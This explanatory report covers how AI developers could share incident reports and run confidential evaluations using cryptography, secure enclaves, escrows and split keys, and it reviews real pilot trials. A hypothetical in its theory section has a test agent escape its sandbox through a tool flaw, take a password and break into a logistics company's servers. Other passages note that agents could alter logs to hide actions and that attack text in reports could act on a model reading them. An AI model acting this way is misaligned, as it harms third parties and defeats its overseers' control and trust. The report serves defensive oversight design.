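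Magrefty also found existing privacy methods inadequate for small datasets and proposed two others. One groups similar values and reports only summaries. The other turns each number into yes-or-no questions and has firms sometimes give a false answer at random. Random false answers work well in a large survey because they largely average out, but if three firms each answer truthfully three times out of four, there is a 58% chance that at least one answer is false. An exchange that buys such a system will also have to judge the seller's promises, and NIST has published guidelines for evaluating claims about differential privacy.

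### Finding out who saw the same attack

A developer under attack may have a list of internet addresses the attacker used, or fingerprints of malicious files. Another developer has a similar list, and neither wants to hand its list over. They can use private set intersection to find which entries appear on both lists.

Exchanging hashes is an obvious shortcut, but it can expose entries such as internet addresses. A hash function turns any file or text into a short code that changes completely if the original changes. There are only about 4.3 billion internet addresses of the older, still common kind, so an ordinary computer can hash them all and look for matches. To prevent this, both sides need to scramble their entries with secrets the other doesn't have.

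In one simple method, a public rule turns each entry into a number, and each side raises numbers to its own secret power modulo 103. In this example, A has seen attacks P and Q, and B has seen Q and R. The rule turns P, Q and R into 64, 14 and 23. A's secret power is 3 and B's is 4.

1. A raises its numbers to the power 3 and sends B the results, 9 and 66.
2. B raises those to the power 4 and returns 72 and 76, in the same order.
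3. B also raises its own numbers to the power 4 and sends A the results, 100 and 93.
4. A raises those to the power 3 and gets 76 and 30.

The number 76 appears on both sides because raising 14 to the power 3 and then 4 gives the same result as raising it to the power 4 and then 3. That number was second on A's list, so A knows that B has also seen Q. A can't work out what R is. Until A tells B about the match, B learns only how long A's list is. Real systems use far larger numbers. The fastest protocols use different techniques and can compare millions of entries in seconds.

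No outside party is involved, but each side has to trust the other's list. A could add addresses that never attacked it to find out whether they attacked B. Limiting the length of lists would slow this down, and so would requiring an outside body to sign each entry first, though that body would then see the entries. A match itself is also sensitive, because it shows that the other company had an incident.

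*Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) proposes that companies limit what they disclose by first estimating privately whether sharing with a particular partner would be worthwhile. If so, they share selected data, such as records of the attacks they have in common. The paper tests this by predicting where attacks will come from, using logs from firewalls and similar defences, and finds that choosing the right partners matters.

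### Reports that wait for a match

A match can also trigger the release of a whole report. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) designed such a system in *Information Escrows*, mainly for sexual harassment at universities. A victim files a complaint with an escrow agent, who keeps it sealed until somebody else accuses the same person. The agent then forwards both complaints, so nobody has to come forward alone. The complaints are also more credible, because the second person couldn't have copied from the first.

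AI developers are also reluctant to report first, and an escrow could hold one developer's report until another reported the same flaw. Ayres and Unkovic think escrows are most useful where people currently stay silent and where more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing. Flaws that affect several companies' models fit that description fairly well.

They worry most about reports that are never matched. They would let depositors file an ordinary complaint at any time, and they suggest that the agent could remind depositors before a legal deadline passes. An escrow could still reduce reporting if people who would have complained openly used it instead. This problem is worse for AI safety, because the escrow would keep a report of a new attack sealed when only one developer has seen it, which is when the others most need the warning.

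People may also file reports just to find out whether somebody else already has, because an immediate release tells them that somebody had. Ayres and Unkovic slightly prefer to bar withdrawals for a year or two, so that nobody can file a report as a test and then quickly withdraw it. They admit that this may put off some genuine users.

Their agent is a single trusted intermediary, and so a custodian. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) divides that role among several organisations. Users register their real identities in advance and receive tokens that let them file anonymously later. The organisations hold only shares of each report and compare reports in scrambled form. No group of fewer than half the organisations can identify who filed a report or read its contents. A majority can reveal both once enough reports match.

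Each depositor chooses the minimum size of the group of matching reports in which theirs can be released. If three depositors ask for groups of at least two, three and five, the system releases nothing. If a fourth then asks for a group of at least three, the system releases the reports from the depositors who asked for two, three and three, and keeps the other one sealed.

Arun and colleagues say that every such escrow is vulnerable to fake reports. A match also reveals who filed the fake, so their defence depends on that person fearing the law or public opinion. They designed the system so that someone filing a fake can detect only reports that would be released at the same time as the fake. To save computing time, the system sometimes reveals that two reports match before releasing them. This reveals little among thousands of students, but an exchange with six developers would offer much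 less anonymity.

### Letting sealed hardware do the reading

With a secure enclave, the parties send their actual records to a computer whose processor encrypts its working memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. A, B and C could send their 4, 0 and 11 to an enclave running a program that adds them up, announces 15 and deletes everything. For complicated work, this is much faster than cryptography. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing a confidential model with confidential questions, reports a computing overhead of under 5%.

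The difficulty is knowing what the enclave is running. A dishonest operator could start a program that copies everything it receives. Trask and colleagues describe how the parties can check:

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the lowest-level code up to the application. The hashes record everything the enclave has loaded.
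2. **Attestation.** The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key derived from a secret that the manufacturer put into it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a genuine chip produced the signature. The signed report also contains a new public key that the enclave made at startup, which users need to open a private connection to it.
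3. **Reproducible builds.** A hash shows that the software is a particular version, but not what that version does. The software's authors therefore publish the source code and arrange the build process so that anybody who repeats it gets an identical file, with an identical hash. A single honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution.
4. **Verification.** Before sending any data, each party checks the chip's signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also checks that the report includes a random number it has just supplied, since an operator could otherwise replay an old report. It sends its data only if everything matches.

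The hashes don't show whether the approved program is safe, and the enclave will run it even if it prints the records. This is a problem when the parties want to keep their code secret as well as their data. Trask and colleagues let a party hide parts of its code if software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

The parties now have to trust the chip maker and the cloud company. Trask and colleagues argue that the two would have to collude to break the protection. But if the chip's secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, the signatures prove nothing. The lowest layers of software are closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer's claims about them. Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off. Researchers have published attacks that broke several enclave designs.

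In their trial, Trask and colleagues could not meet all of their conditions. Outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, because the builds include private signing keys. Google owned the model under test and ran the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation report. The evaluator therefore had to rely on Google to confirm that its questions had stayed secret from Google. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that this requires more trust in the company and plan to revisit the arrangement.

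The two approaches can be combined. Arun and colleagues suggest that each organisation in their escrow could run its part in an enclave. Anyone who wanted to read the reports early would then have to break the hardware protection as well as win over a majority of the organisations.

### Proving that nobody changed the record

Keeping a record secret doesn't stop its owner from altering it. A developer that keeps its own evaluation results can quietly improve a bad score before showing it to a regulator.

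To prevent this, the developer can publish a commitment on the day of the test. It hashes the result together with a long random number and publishes the hash. When it later reveals the result and the random number, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Without the random number, a competitor could work out a whole-number score from 0 to 100 by hashing all 101 possible values. An evaluator can use the same method to show that it fixed its questions before it saw the model's answers.

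A commitment shows only that a record existed by a certain date, and the record may have been false from the start. A developer could also publish commitments to a good result and a bad one and later reveal only the good one. If the developer loses the record, it can't be recovered from the hash.

An append-only log makes selective disclosure harder. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and continues until a single hash covers the whole log. With eight entries, the operator can prove that entry 3 is included by supplying three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. With a million entries, the proof takes twenty hashes. If the operator removes or edits an old entry, the top hash changes, and anyone who kept an earlier copy of that hash can detect the change. The operator could still show different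 versions of the log to different people, so users have to compare their top hashes. The operator can also refuse to add an entry.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further and shows that a statement about a hidden record is true. The powers of 8 modulo 103, which repeat every 17 steps, again provide a small example. A developer wants to prove that it knows which exponent gives 72 without revealing that the exponent is 7.

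1. The developer picks a random number, here 4, and sends 8⁴, which is 79.
2. The checker picks a random challenge, here 3.
3. The developer computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which is 8 modulo 17, and sends 8.
4. The checker computes 8⁸, which is 61, and 79 × 72³, which is also 61.

A developer who didn't know the answer would have to guess the challenge in advance, with a 1 in 17 chance of success. Real systems make this chance negligible. The checker learns nothing about the 7, because it could have invented the same exchange on its own by starting with the final 8 and the challenge of 3, then working backwards to 79.

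The same idea works for long calculations. A developer could publish a commitment to its model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and later prove that a given answer came from running those weights on a given question. An evaluator would then know, without seeing the weights, that the developer hadn't swapped in a safer model for the test. The evaluator still wouldn't know whether customers get the same model. Such a proof takes far more computing than running the model. An enclave can attest to the same thing with less computing, for anyone who trusts the hardware.

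Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say that model owners might game an audit by deleting a model's logs or by swapping the audited model for another. They list zero-knowledge proofs among the tools used by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, but say that future versions could include checks against this kind of cheating. Auditors can catch a deletion only if the developer commits to each log entry as it is made, because a commitment made after an incident covers only what the developer chose to keep.

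Proofs can also limit how much a false entry distorts the secure sum. Each developer can prove that its hidden number lies between 0 and 20, so none can enter a million, but C can still enter 0 instead of 11.

### Why stories are harder than counts

All the cryptographic examples above involve numbers or exact matches. Addition takes little computation, the answer is short, and the parties can decide in advance how much it may reveal. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that SCRAM computed only counts and sums, which were chosen beforehand. Even then, one firm entered its data in the wrong format and caused problems for the analysis. A clerk with access to the figures could have spotted the error quickly, but the system was designed so that nobody could see them.

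The parties also have to count the same things. If A includes near misses and C follows the EU's definition of a serious incident, their total of 15 means very little. They could solve this with a common form, at least for fields such as dates, model versions and types of harm.

Free text is harder to match. One developer may write that an agent "used a leftover password", and another that a model "reused credentials from an earlier task". An engineer would suspect the same flaw, but the two sentences have different hashes, so private set intersection would not match them. Ayres and Unkovic consider judging whether reports match to be perhaps the hardest part of running an escrow, even when a human screens them and the accused person's name is known. A complaint about threats over grades and one about crude jokes may concern the same professor, and the escrow agent has to decide whether they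 are similar enough to release. Developers reporting a new flaw in an AI system don't even have an agreed name to match on.

A joint computation also needs a question chosen in advance, but much of the value of a failure report lies in details that nobody knew to ask about. In OpenMined's basic procedure, as Beers and Toner describe it, a researcher proposes a question and the owner of the data approves or rejects it. Owners could refuse any question in the cases they describe, and Beers and Toner suggest that the law may have to compel answers to important ones.

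Enclaves are a partial exception because they can run any program, including a language model that reads two reports and judges whether they describe the same flaw. The parties would see only a "yes" or "no". But the model could be wrong, and nobody outside the enclave could check its reasoning without seeing the reports. Reports of attacks on AI systems may also contain the text used in the attack, which could work on the model reading them. If the answer is "yes", the developers still need to know what went wrong and how to fix it, so somebody will have to read at least part of a report.

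## Theory: five ways to arrange an exchange, and where each can fail

An invented incident shows how the arrangements differ. Developer A is testing an agent in a closed environment. The agent may install software only through a download tool that thousands of companies use. On a Monday morning, the agent discovers a flaw in the tool that lets it reach the open internet. There it finds a password and enters the servers of a small logistics company. A's engineers notice at 9 a.m. and shut the agent down.

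The first page of A's report names the tool, the version and a setting that closes the gap. The second page names A and the logistics company. The rest is logs and A's account of why its monitoring failed.

A can phone the logistics company and the tool's supplier straight away, and should not have to go through an exchange to do so. The supplier may have reporting duties of its own. Where the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies, manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a problem and a notification within 72 hours, according to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026). An exchange matters for the tool's other users, and for developers and evaluators who want to know why the agent looked for a way out.

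### One body that reads everything

A uploads the report at 11 a.m. A duty officer reads it, asks A a few questions, tests the flaw on the body's own copy of the tool, and sends an alert that afternoon.

This assumes that A files promptly. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give AI providers 24 hours to notify a government agency, so A could wait until Tuesday morning. The agency could then investigate and demand that all relevant providers change their security procedures. The Linux Foundation's published draft rules for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which are open for comment, would give members four business days to report an incident, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the exchange might not hear about A's agent until Friday.

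The body also has to know whom to alert. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to model developers, hosting services, app developers and government agencies. They argue that flaws often carry over between similar AI systems, and that researchers often report them to only one of the affected companies. The Center would tell the public later, and companies could ask for more time to fix the flaw first. If the tool's supplier asks for another month and the Center agrees, customers who would have switched the tool off keep running it.

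The body can read, alter, withhold, release or lose the report. A thief who breaks in may get every report the body has received. A court could get them all with one order, unless a law protects the body.

### An intermediary that destroys the names

This arrangement starts with the neutral third party described in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), but here the third party also deletes its record of who sent the incident report. It can still warn people on Monday, because the incident report's first page names neither A nor the logistics company.

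Deleting the name protects A if somebody later breaks into the intermediary's systems or takes it to court. It also prevents the intermediary from following up with A. If developer B reports a similar escape two weeks later, the intermediary can't ask A whether its agent behaved the same way. It could keep names for 30 days, but a thief or a court would then have 30 days to get them. A court might also order it to stop deleting names.

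The intermediary's job is to alter reports, so once it has destroyed the original, outsiders can't tell a necessary edit from a dishonest one. A could tell the difference, but would have to give up its anonymity to complain.

De-identification might not work here, since few developers run such tests and the logistics company knows whose agent broke in. But a reporter can stay anonymous even when reporting is mandatory. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's rules on aviation incidents, which require people to report, require the reports to be de-identified, and call for non-punitive treatment of the reporter.

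### A store that any three of five holders can open

No one appears to have published a proposal to hold AI incident reports under split keys. The design here combines known parts: threshold decryption, an ordinary file server and an approved reader. It most closely resembles Arun and colleagues' escrow for misconduct complaints.

1. A signs the report, encrypts it with the group's public key and uploads it.
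2. The server tells the five key holders that an urgent report has arrived.
3. Each holder that agrees to open it sends a partial decryption to an analyst the group has approved.
4. Once three have arrived, the analyst reads the report, tests the flaw and sends out a warning.

Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, so without the signature, whoever runs the server could replace A's report with an invented one. Even with the signature, they can delete their copy, and the report is then lost unless A has also sent it to a second server.

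The analyst can start reading once the third-fastest holder responds. If the five holders take 1, 3, 8, 20 and 50 hours, the wait is 8 hours. It would be 20 hours in a 4-of-5 scheme, and 50 if all five had to agree. A could avoid the delay by leaving the first page unencrypted, so that the server's staff could send the warning at once, but anyone who broke into the server would then learn about a flaw that the supplier had not yet fixed.

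Encryption doesn't hide when a report is filed. If A connects to the server two hours after a break-in that has made the news, an observer can guess what the report is about. In the escrow by Arun and colleagues, honest organisations file dummy complaints at random times to hide the real ones.

### Joint answers only

With joint computation, A shares nothing on Monday. At the end of the quarter, the developers calculate that their agents escaped 15 times in total. That count may help a regulator follow the trend, but it doesn't warn anyone about the tool.

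The developers could also use private set intersection to compare lists of tools that their agents have broken out through. A and B would find a match only if agents at both companies had already broken out through the same tool. The comparison therefore wouldn't warn companies where this hasn't happened yet, and they need the warning most.

Comparing A's list of flawed tools with B's list of tools in use would be more useful, because B would learn that it is running a tool A knows is flawed. But if they compare lists every Friday, B remains exposed for four days. B could also discover A's whole list by entering every tool it can think of. It would be simpler for A to send B the name of the tool.

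Nobody outside A can read the report, and nobody outside A can check it either. A can withhold it by entering nothing.

### Peers that keep their own records

By 10 a.m., A's security team has sent the first page to people it knows at B and C, who test the flaw on their own machines and change the setting before lunch. Anyone who has the tool can check the flaw this way, but B and C can't check A's explanation of the agent's behaviour because they have neither the model nor the logs.

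This is the fastest of the five arrangements for B and C, but Developer D, a small firm that nobody at A knows, hears nothing, and neither do the other companies that use the tool.

Every recipient now has a copy that it can forward or lose, and that a court can demand. A can limit the damage by sending only the first page.

Competitors who exchange information may also worry about antitrust law. In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted the sharing of information about cybersecurity threats. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes a similar exemption for AI safety. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that existing protections don't necessarily cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as poisoning a model's training data. If that is right, A could probably warn B about the download tool, but it would be less clear whether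 A could explain how the agent's training had contributed.

### The five arrangements compared

The table leaves out A's own copy. Under all five arrangements, A can alter or lose that copy, and a court can demand it.

| | Central body | Intermediary | 3-of-5 store | Joint computation | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the report? | The body | The intermediary; others see it without names | Any three holders acting together, and the analyst | Nobody | Each recipient, as far as A shares it |
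| Who can alter it? | The body | The intermediary | The analyst, after opening | Nobody, but A can enter false data | Each recipient, in its own copy |
| Who can withhold it? | The body | The intermediary | Any three holders, the server's operator or the analyst | A | A |
| Who can lose it? | The body | The intermediary | The server's operator, or three holders who lose their key shares | Nobody | Each recipient, in its own copy |
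| Whom can a court compel? | The body | The intermediary, which can't name A after deletion | Three holders within its reach, or the analyst | Only A, for the full report | Each recipient |
| When do other users hear? | The same day | The same day | When three holders have responded and the analyst has finished | At the next comparison, if at all | Within hours, if A knows them |
| Who checks that it is true? | The body | The intermediary, until it deletes the name | The analyst, after opening | Nobody | Recipients can test the flaw but not the rest |

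If an arrangement keeps everyone from reading the report, nobody can use the report to warn people or check the facts. The 3-of-5 store only delays when the report can be read, so its usefulness depends on how quickly the holders respond and whether they want the report opened.

### Who sits in the quorum

In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three holders can open a report or block its release. If three of the holders are developers, they can block a report that embarrasses one of them. They can also open a report that an outside researcher has filed about their models, without asking the other two holders.

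Giving developers only two seats solves this particular problem, but the holders may have other things in common. This group looks balanced at first:

| Holder | Kind of organisation | Country | Where it keeps its key share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | US | Cloud company X |
| 2 | Developer | US | Cloud company Y |
| 3 | Evaluator | UK | Cloud company X |
| 4 | University | US | Its own servers |
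| 5 | Insurer | Switzerland | Cloud company X |

No single type of organisation has three seats, but holders 1, 2 and 4 are all in the US, so American courts could order all three to open a report or forbid them from opening it. Holders 1, 3 and 5 all use cloud company X. A breach there could expose three shares, and an outage would leave only two holders able to respond.

The group could replace the American university with a Canadian one and have the insurer use its own servers. No more than two holders would then be in the same country or use the same cloud company. But many frontier developers are American, and a group with two American developers would have to exclude every other American organisation, including the US government's AI institute. Even this might not be enough, because a British evaluator with an office in California may have to obey courts in both countries.

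Holders can also depend on one another financially. If the evaluator earns most of its income from testing models for the two developers, it may vote with them.

A holder's own incidents create another difficulty. If A is holder 1 and steps aside from decisions about its own report, four holders remain and any two of them can block the report. The rule is meant to stop A from protecting itself, but it would make it easier for A's allies to protect A. The group could avoid this by appointing a substitute holder in advance and giving it its own share, but a thief would then have one more holder to target.

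The group can also set different thresholds for different parts of a report. It could encrypt the first page so that any two holders can open it, in which case blocking a warning would take four refusals. It could require four holders to open the logs, which would make them hard to leak but would let any two developers among the holders keep investigators away from them for good.

### What a court can demand

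The most detailed discussion of this question comes from outside AI. Callisto, an American non-profit, built a system that compares reports of sexual misconduct and lets them be opened when two people name the same perpetrator. It splits its keys with Shamir's method. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Callisto* that if a Callisto employee had access to a key, a subpoena (a court's demand for evidence) would force Callisto to have that employee decrypt the data. Callisto therefore gives its staff no keys to the sensitive parts of a report. Only outside lawyers can open those parts, after a match, and attorney-client privilege protects what they read.

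According to Rajan and colleagues, information is generally safe from such demands when nobody can decrypt it or when a privilege protects it. Neither condition would clearly cover the five key holders of an AI exchange. No holder can decrypt A's report alone, but any three can together, and a court that can compel one holder may be able to compel three. Privilege looks unlikely to help, because A would be filing the report to warn other companies, not to get legal advice.

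A court may not need to deal with each holder separately. CoinDesk (2023) reported that in February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis, a cryptocurrency platform, to retrieve stolen funds that a hacker had deposited there. A group of twelve signing keys controlled the platform's contracts, and any four were enough to act, according to Blockworks Research's *Jump Executes Counter Exploit Against Wormhole Exploiter*. Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi* reports that Oasis added an outside party to the group, and that party changed the contract's code and took the funds. Oasis said the recovery relied on a previously unknown weakness in the group's access.

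The comparison with an incident exchange is inexact because those keys authorised changes to software, whereas an exchange's keys decrypt files, and nobody can create a working key share by adding a name to a list. But a court could order the exchange's software supplier to issue an update that copies each report the next time the key holders open it.

Courts sometimes have good reasons to demand a report; the logistics company, for example, may want compensation. Splitting the exchange's key among five countries could make the exchange's copy practically impossible to obtain, but the company can still sue A and demand A's own logs. The split key then does little for A, which has the most to lose and holds the full record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that organisations face legal uncertainty when they document and share incidents. Only a law limiting how courts may use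 such reports could reduce that uncertainty for the copy A keeps.

### What remains centralised

Five independent holders may all depend on one software supplier. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that splits its users' keys among several cloud providers but keeps administrative control of all the machines, so an attacker who steals the company's credentials gets everything. The paper also found that when firms use split keys to hold cryptocurrency, customers are protected only if the firm was honest when it set up the system. If a firm locks itself out of the machines afterwards, it can't fix bugs.

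Dauterman and colleagues propose letting users check the system themselves. Each holder runs the software in a secure enclave, preferably on chips from different manufacturers. The enclaves attest to the version they are running and keep an append-only log of every update. Before filing a report, a developer could compare the versions at all five holders and notice if one had changed. This comparison wouldn't catch a bug or a well-hidden back door in the published code. Someone also has to decide which version is correct and who may change it. Lo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Trust Through the Lens of Software Architecture*, found the same need for coordination in blockchains, which are supposed to have no central authority.

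Whoever controls the membership list decides who receives a warning. *AI Integrity* proposes a sharing centre of five American AI developers, four cloud companies and four US security and intelligence bodies. Developer D, most other users of the download tool, the tool's supplier and all independent evaluators would not be members, so they would not receive a report that A sent to the centre. Splitting the keys among the thirteen members would not give them access either.

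The log-in service is an easily overlooked point of failure. If it goes down, A can't file a report, however many key holders are available. A dishonest operator can create false members and file reports in their names. The escrow designed by Arun and colleagues relies on an authority, such as an employer or university, to confirm each user's identity. An exchange could accept log-ins from any of three authorities, which would keep it running if one failed, but any one of the three could then let in an impostor. Requiring two authorities to confirm each member would make it harder for impostors to get in, but also harder for A to log in.

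Someone also has to define which events to report. The EU's definition requires harm. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share one definition with four categories, three of which require actual harm. If A's agent only looked around the logistics company's servers, those three categories would not apply. The Frontier Model Forum also wants definitions based on types of harm.

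A may not know whether an incident caused any harm. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that the developer who first notices certain incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, is unlikely to see the damage that results. If A decides that nothing serious happened and files no report, none of the five arrangements will help.

They all also depend on A's logs. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent could alter its logs to hide what it did, and that an attacker who knows the reporting rules could design an attack that never shows up in a report. Tamper-evident logs would help establish when A noticed the escape and what it knew at the time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes such logs but acknowledges that they can't determine whether an incident is reportable.

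### The case for a central body, and against it

Speed is the simplest argument for a central body. One duty officer can read a report, call the sender and issue an alert without asking four other organisations. Gekker and colleagues want sharing systems to put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness. They also note that few people have expertise in both machine learning and cybersecurity, which makes several bodies hard to staff.

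A central body is also better placed to find patterns. Suppose B's agent escapes through a different tool a month later, and C's agent tries to but fails. Each event looks minor, and the tools have different names, so an automatic comparison would not connect them. An analyst who had read all three reports might notice that the agents had been through similar training. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit, makes a similar case for a national database, saying that companies could investigate a root cause if they saw several incidents together. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the federal government should run such a hub, partly because many agencies already know how to handle sensitive data.

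Accountability is harder to judge. A legislature can question the head of a central body about a warning that came too late, whereas five key holders can blame each other. But outsiders can question the body only about reports they know exist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes accountability as crucial when only a small group can see the full details, and a central body is such a group. The quorum could keep a public record of when each report arrived and which holders agreed to open it, which would show who caused a delay. A central body could publish its arrival and release times too, but there would be no independent records to check them against.

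The main objection to a central body is that everyone has to trust it. Arun and colleagues point out that people may doubt whether a commercial escrow is independent of its funders, or a government escrow of powerful officials. If A trusts only an industry body and B trusts only a government agency, their reports are never pooled, and the advantage in finding patterns is lost. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions. A developer may well be less candid about its mistakes with a body that can fine it.

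Dividing control is slow and expensive, however. Dauterman and colleagues report that Meta, despite its resources, initially needed months to bring each new advertiser into a joint computation system. They also report that bugs were hard to find and fix in a system that ran across organisations with no common process for releasing software. An exchange with five key holders would probably face similar problems before it received its first report.

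The case for a central body is strongest for the first page of A's report, which contains few of A's secrets and which thousands of companies need on Monday. It is weakest for the logs, which could do A the most harm and which only a few investigators need, usually much later. A central body could send out the first page while a quorum guarded the logs, provided A separated the two before filing.

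## Trials: confidential models, benchmarks and incident records

Several groups have tried parts of these arrangements with real organisations. Some trials tested a confidential model on confidential questions, and others added up figures that firms would not show each other. None appears to have involved one AI developer sending a written incident report to another. The trials provide evidence about costs, delays and mistakes, but only for parts of an exchange.

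### GPT-2 and five rows of biology questions

In 2024, OpenMined ran a pilot with Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Safety Institute to find out whether a company and a government body could agree on a test and run it when neither was allowed to see the other's material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as, to their knowledge, the first practical test of enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chip for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

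The pilot used a public model and public data. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the Institute's confidential data.

Each organisation kept its stand-in on its own server, next to a made-up version the other could look at. A researcher wrote the test code using the made-up versions, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. The model and the questions then went over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which ran the code, returned the result to the researcher and shut down. Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that checked the enclave's attestation, so Anthropic and the Institute did not have to rely on each other to check it.

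Accounts differ on how long this took. Beers and Toner say the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the data were in the enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report 28 minutes and 3 seconds for the whole process of writing, approving and running the test, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People talking and reviewing took up the rest, about 96% of the time.

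The 28-minute figure probably understates the burden of getting approval. The lawyers had no secrets to protect, and everyone who needed to approve the test was already on the call. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had planned to measure the burden by how long each organisation took to gather its approvals for the pilot, but the time they published covers only the call.

Participants also said the process exposed them to too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without making users read the certificates. This is reasonable, but somebody would have to decide when the icon should appear, and participants who can't follow the checks themselves would have to trust that person.

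In the pilot, Anthropic could read the Institute's test code and the researcher could see the model's architecture, both of which a real evaluation would need to hide. Beers and Toner concluded that handling the largest models would take a lot of engineering, but that the foundational research problems had been solved.

### A confidential Google model and unused prompts

The 2026 trial in *Double Blind Evals* had real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model whose weights it does not release. Two evaluators tested it separately:

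- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons.
- Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts, which tried to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Prompts that a developer sees may end up in its training data, and a later model will then score well because it was trained on the test. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator that sends its prompts through a developer's ordinary service can rely only on a contract and the developer's promise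 not to keep them.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, the evaluator prepares its prompts and test code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can also switch it off, but has no other special power.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed hash of the software it is running.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark for the other to practise on.
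5. Each uploads its real material and code, hiding parts of the code if necessary.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it. For hidden parts, the enclave confirms that they call only functions from an approved list.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they chose beforehand.

The trial fell short at step 6. To make all the code checkable, Google would have had to run Gemini using only components from open-source libraries. The team decided this was too much engineering for the project, so some proprietary code could not be inspected or checked against the list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

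Google also ran the cloud and the service that verified the attestation, and outsiders could not reproduce some of the system software. The 2024 pilot was better designed in that neither Anthropic nor the British institute owned the cloud.

The trial is therefore better evidence of protection against accidents than against deliberate cheating. A prompt that passes through an enclave won't end up in an ordinary server log that somebody later adds to a training set. But AVERI could not have ruled out that the uninspected code did something it shouldn't. Testing later Gemini models on the same prompts and on new ones of similar difficulty could reveal a leak. If a model does much better on the old prompts, they have probably leaked.

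Trask and colleagues do not publish any scores, so readers can't learn how safe the model was or compare the results with an ordinary test. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them outside the enclave. It is also unclear which version of the benchmark AVERI used, because the paper refers to AIRR 1.0 in one place and AIRR 1.4 in another. The paper's authors include staff from every participating organisation, and there is no independent account.

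The overhead of under 5% is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from a 2023 post on Nvidia's technical blog and Trask and colleagues did not report a measurement of their own. They say that legal agreements, code review and coordination between people have replaced computing as the main bottleneck. That matches the 2024 pilot, although they do not say how many weeks or how much money these steps took. Each new evaluator would presumably need an agreement too, and the trial does not show whether testing the next version of the same model would be quicker.

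Trask and colleagues call the model "frontier-class", but it ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. They acknowledge that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters and would need clusters of enclaves, which they plan to try next. Clusters also create a new way to leak secrets, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details of a model, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had warned after the first pilot. Beers and Toner's view that only engineering remained was therefore somewhat optimistic.

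### Linking the test to the model customers use

A developer could pass an evaluation with a safe model and then sell a different one. Neither enclave trial addressed this, but the prototype in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) does. The four researchers are all at Cambridge and used an open model (Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) and standard benchmarks, so they had no real secrets to protect either.

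The audit runs in an enclave, which publishes a signed statement containing the overall score and hashes of the model, test code and test questions. When a customer sends a question, another enclave loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the one in the audit. Otherwise, the customer receives the answer with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score. A customer who gets a bad answer can show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the audit.

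Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and toxic output. They compared four set-ups. Their Amazon enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
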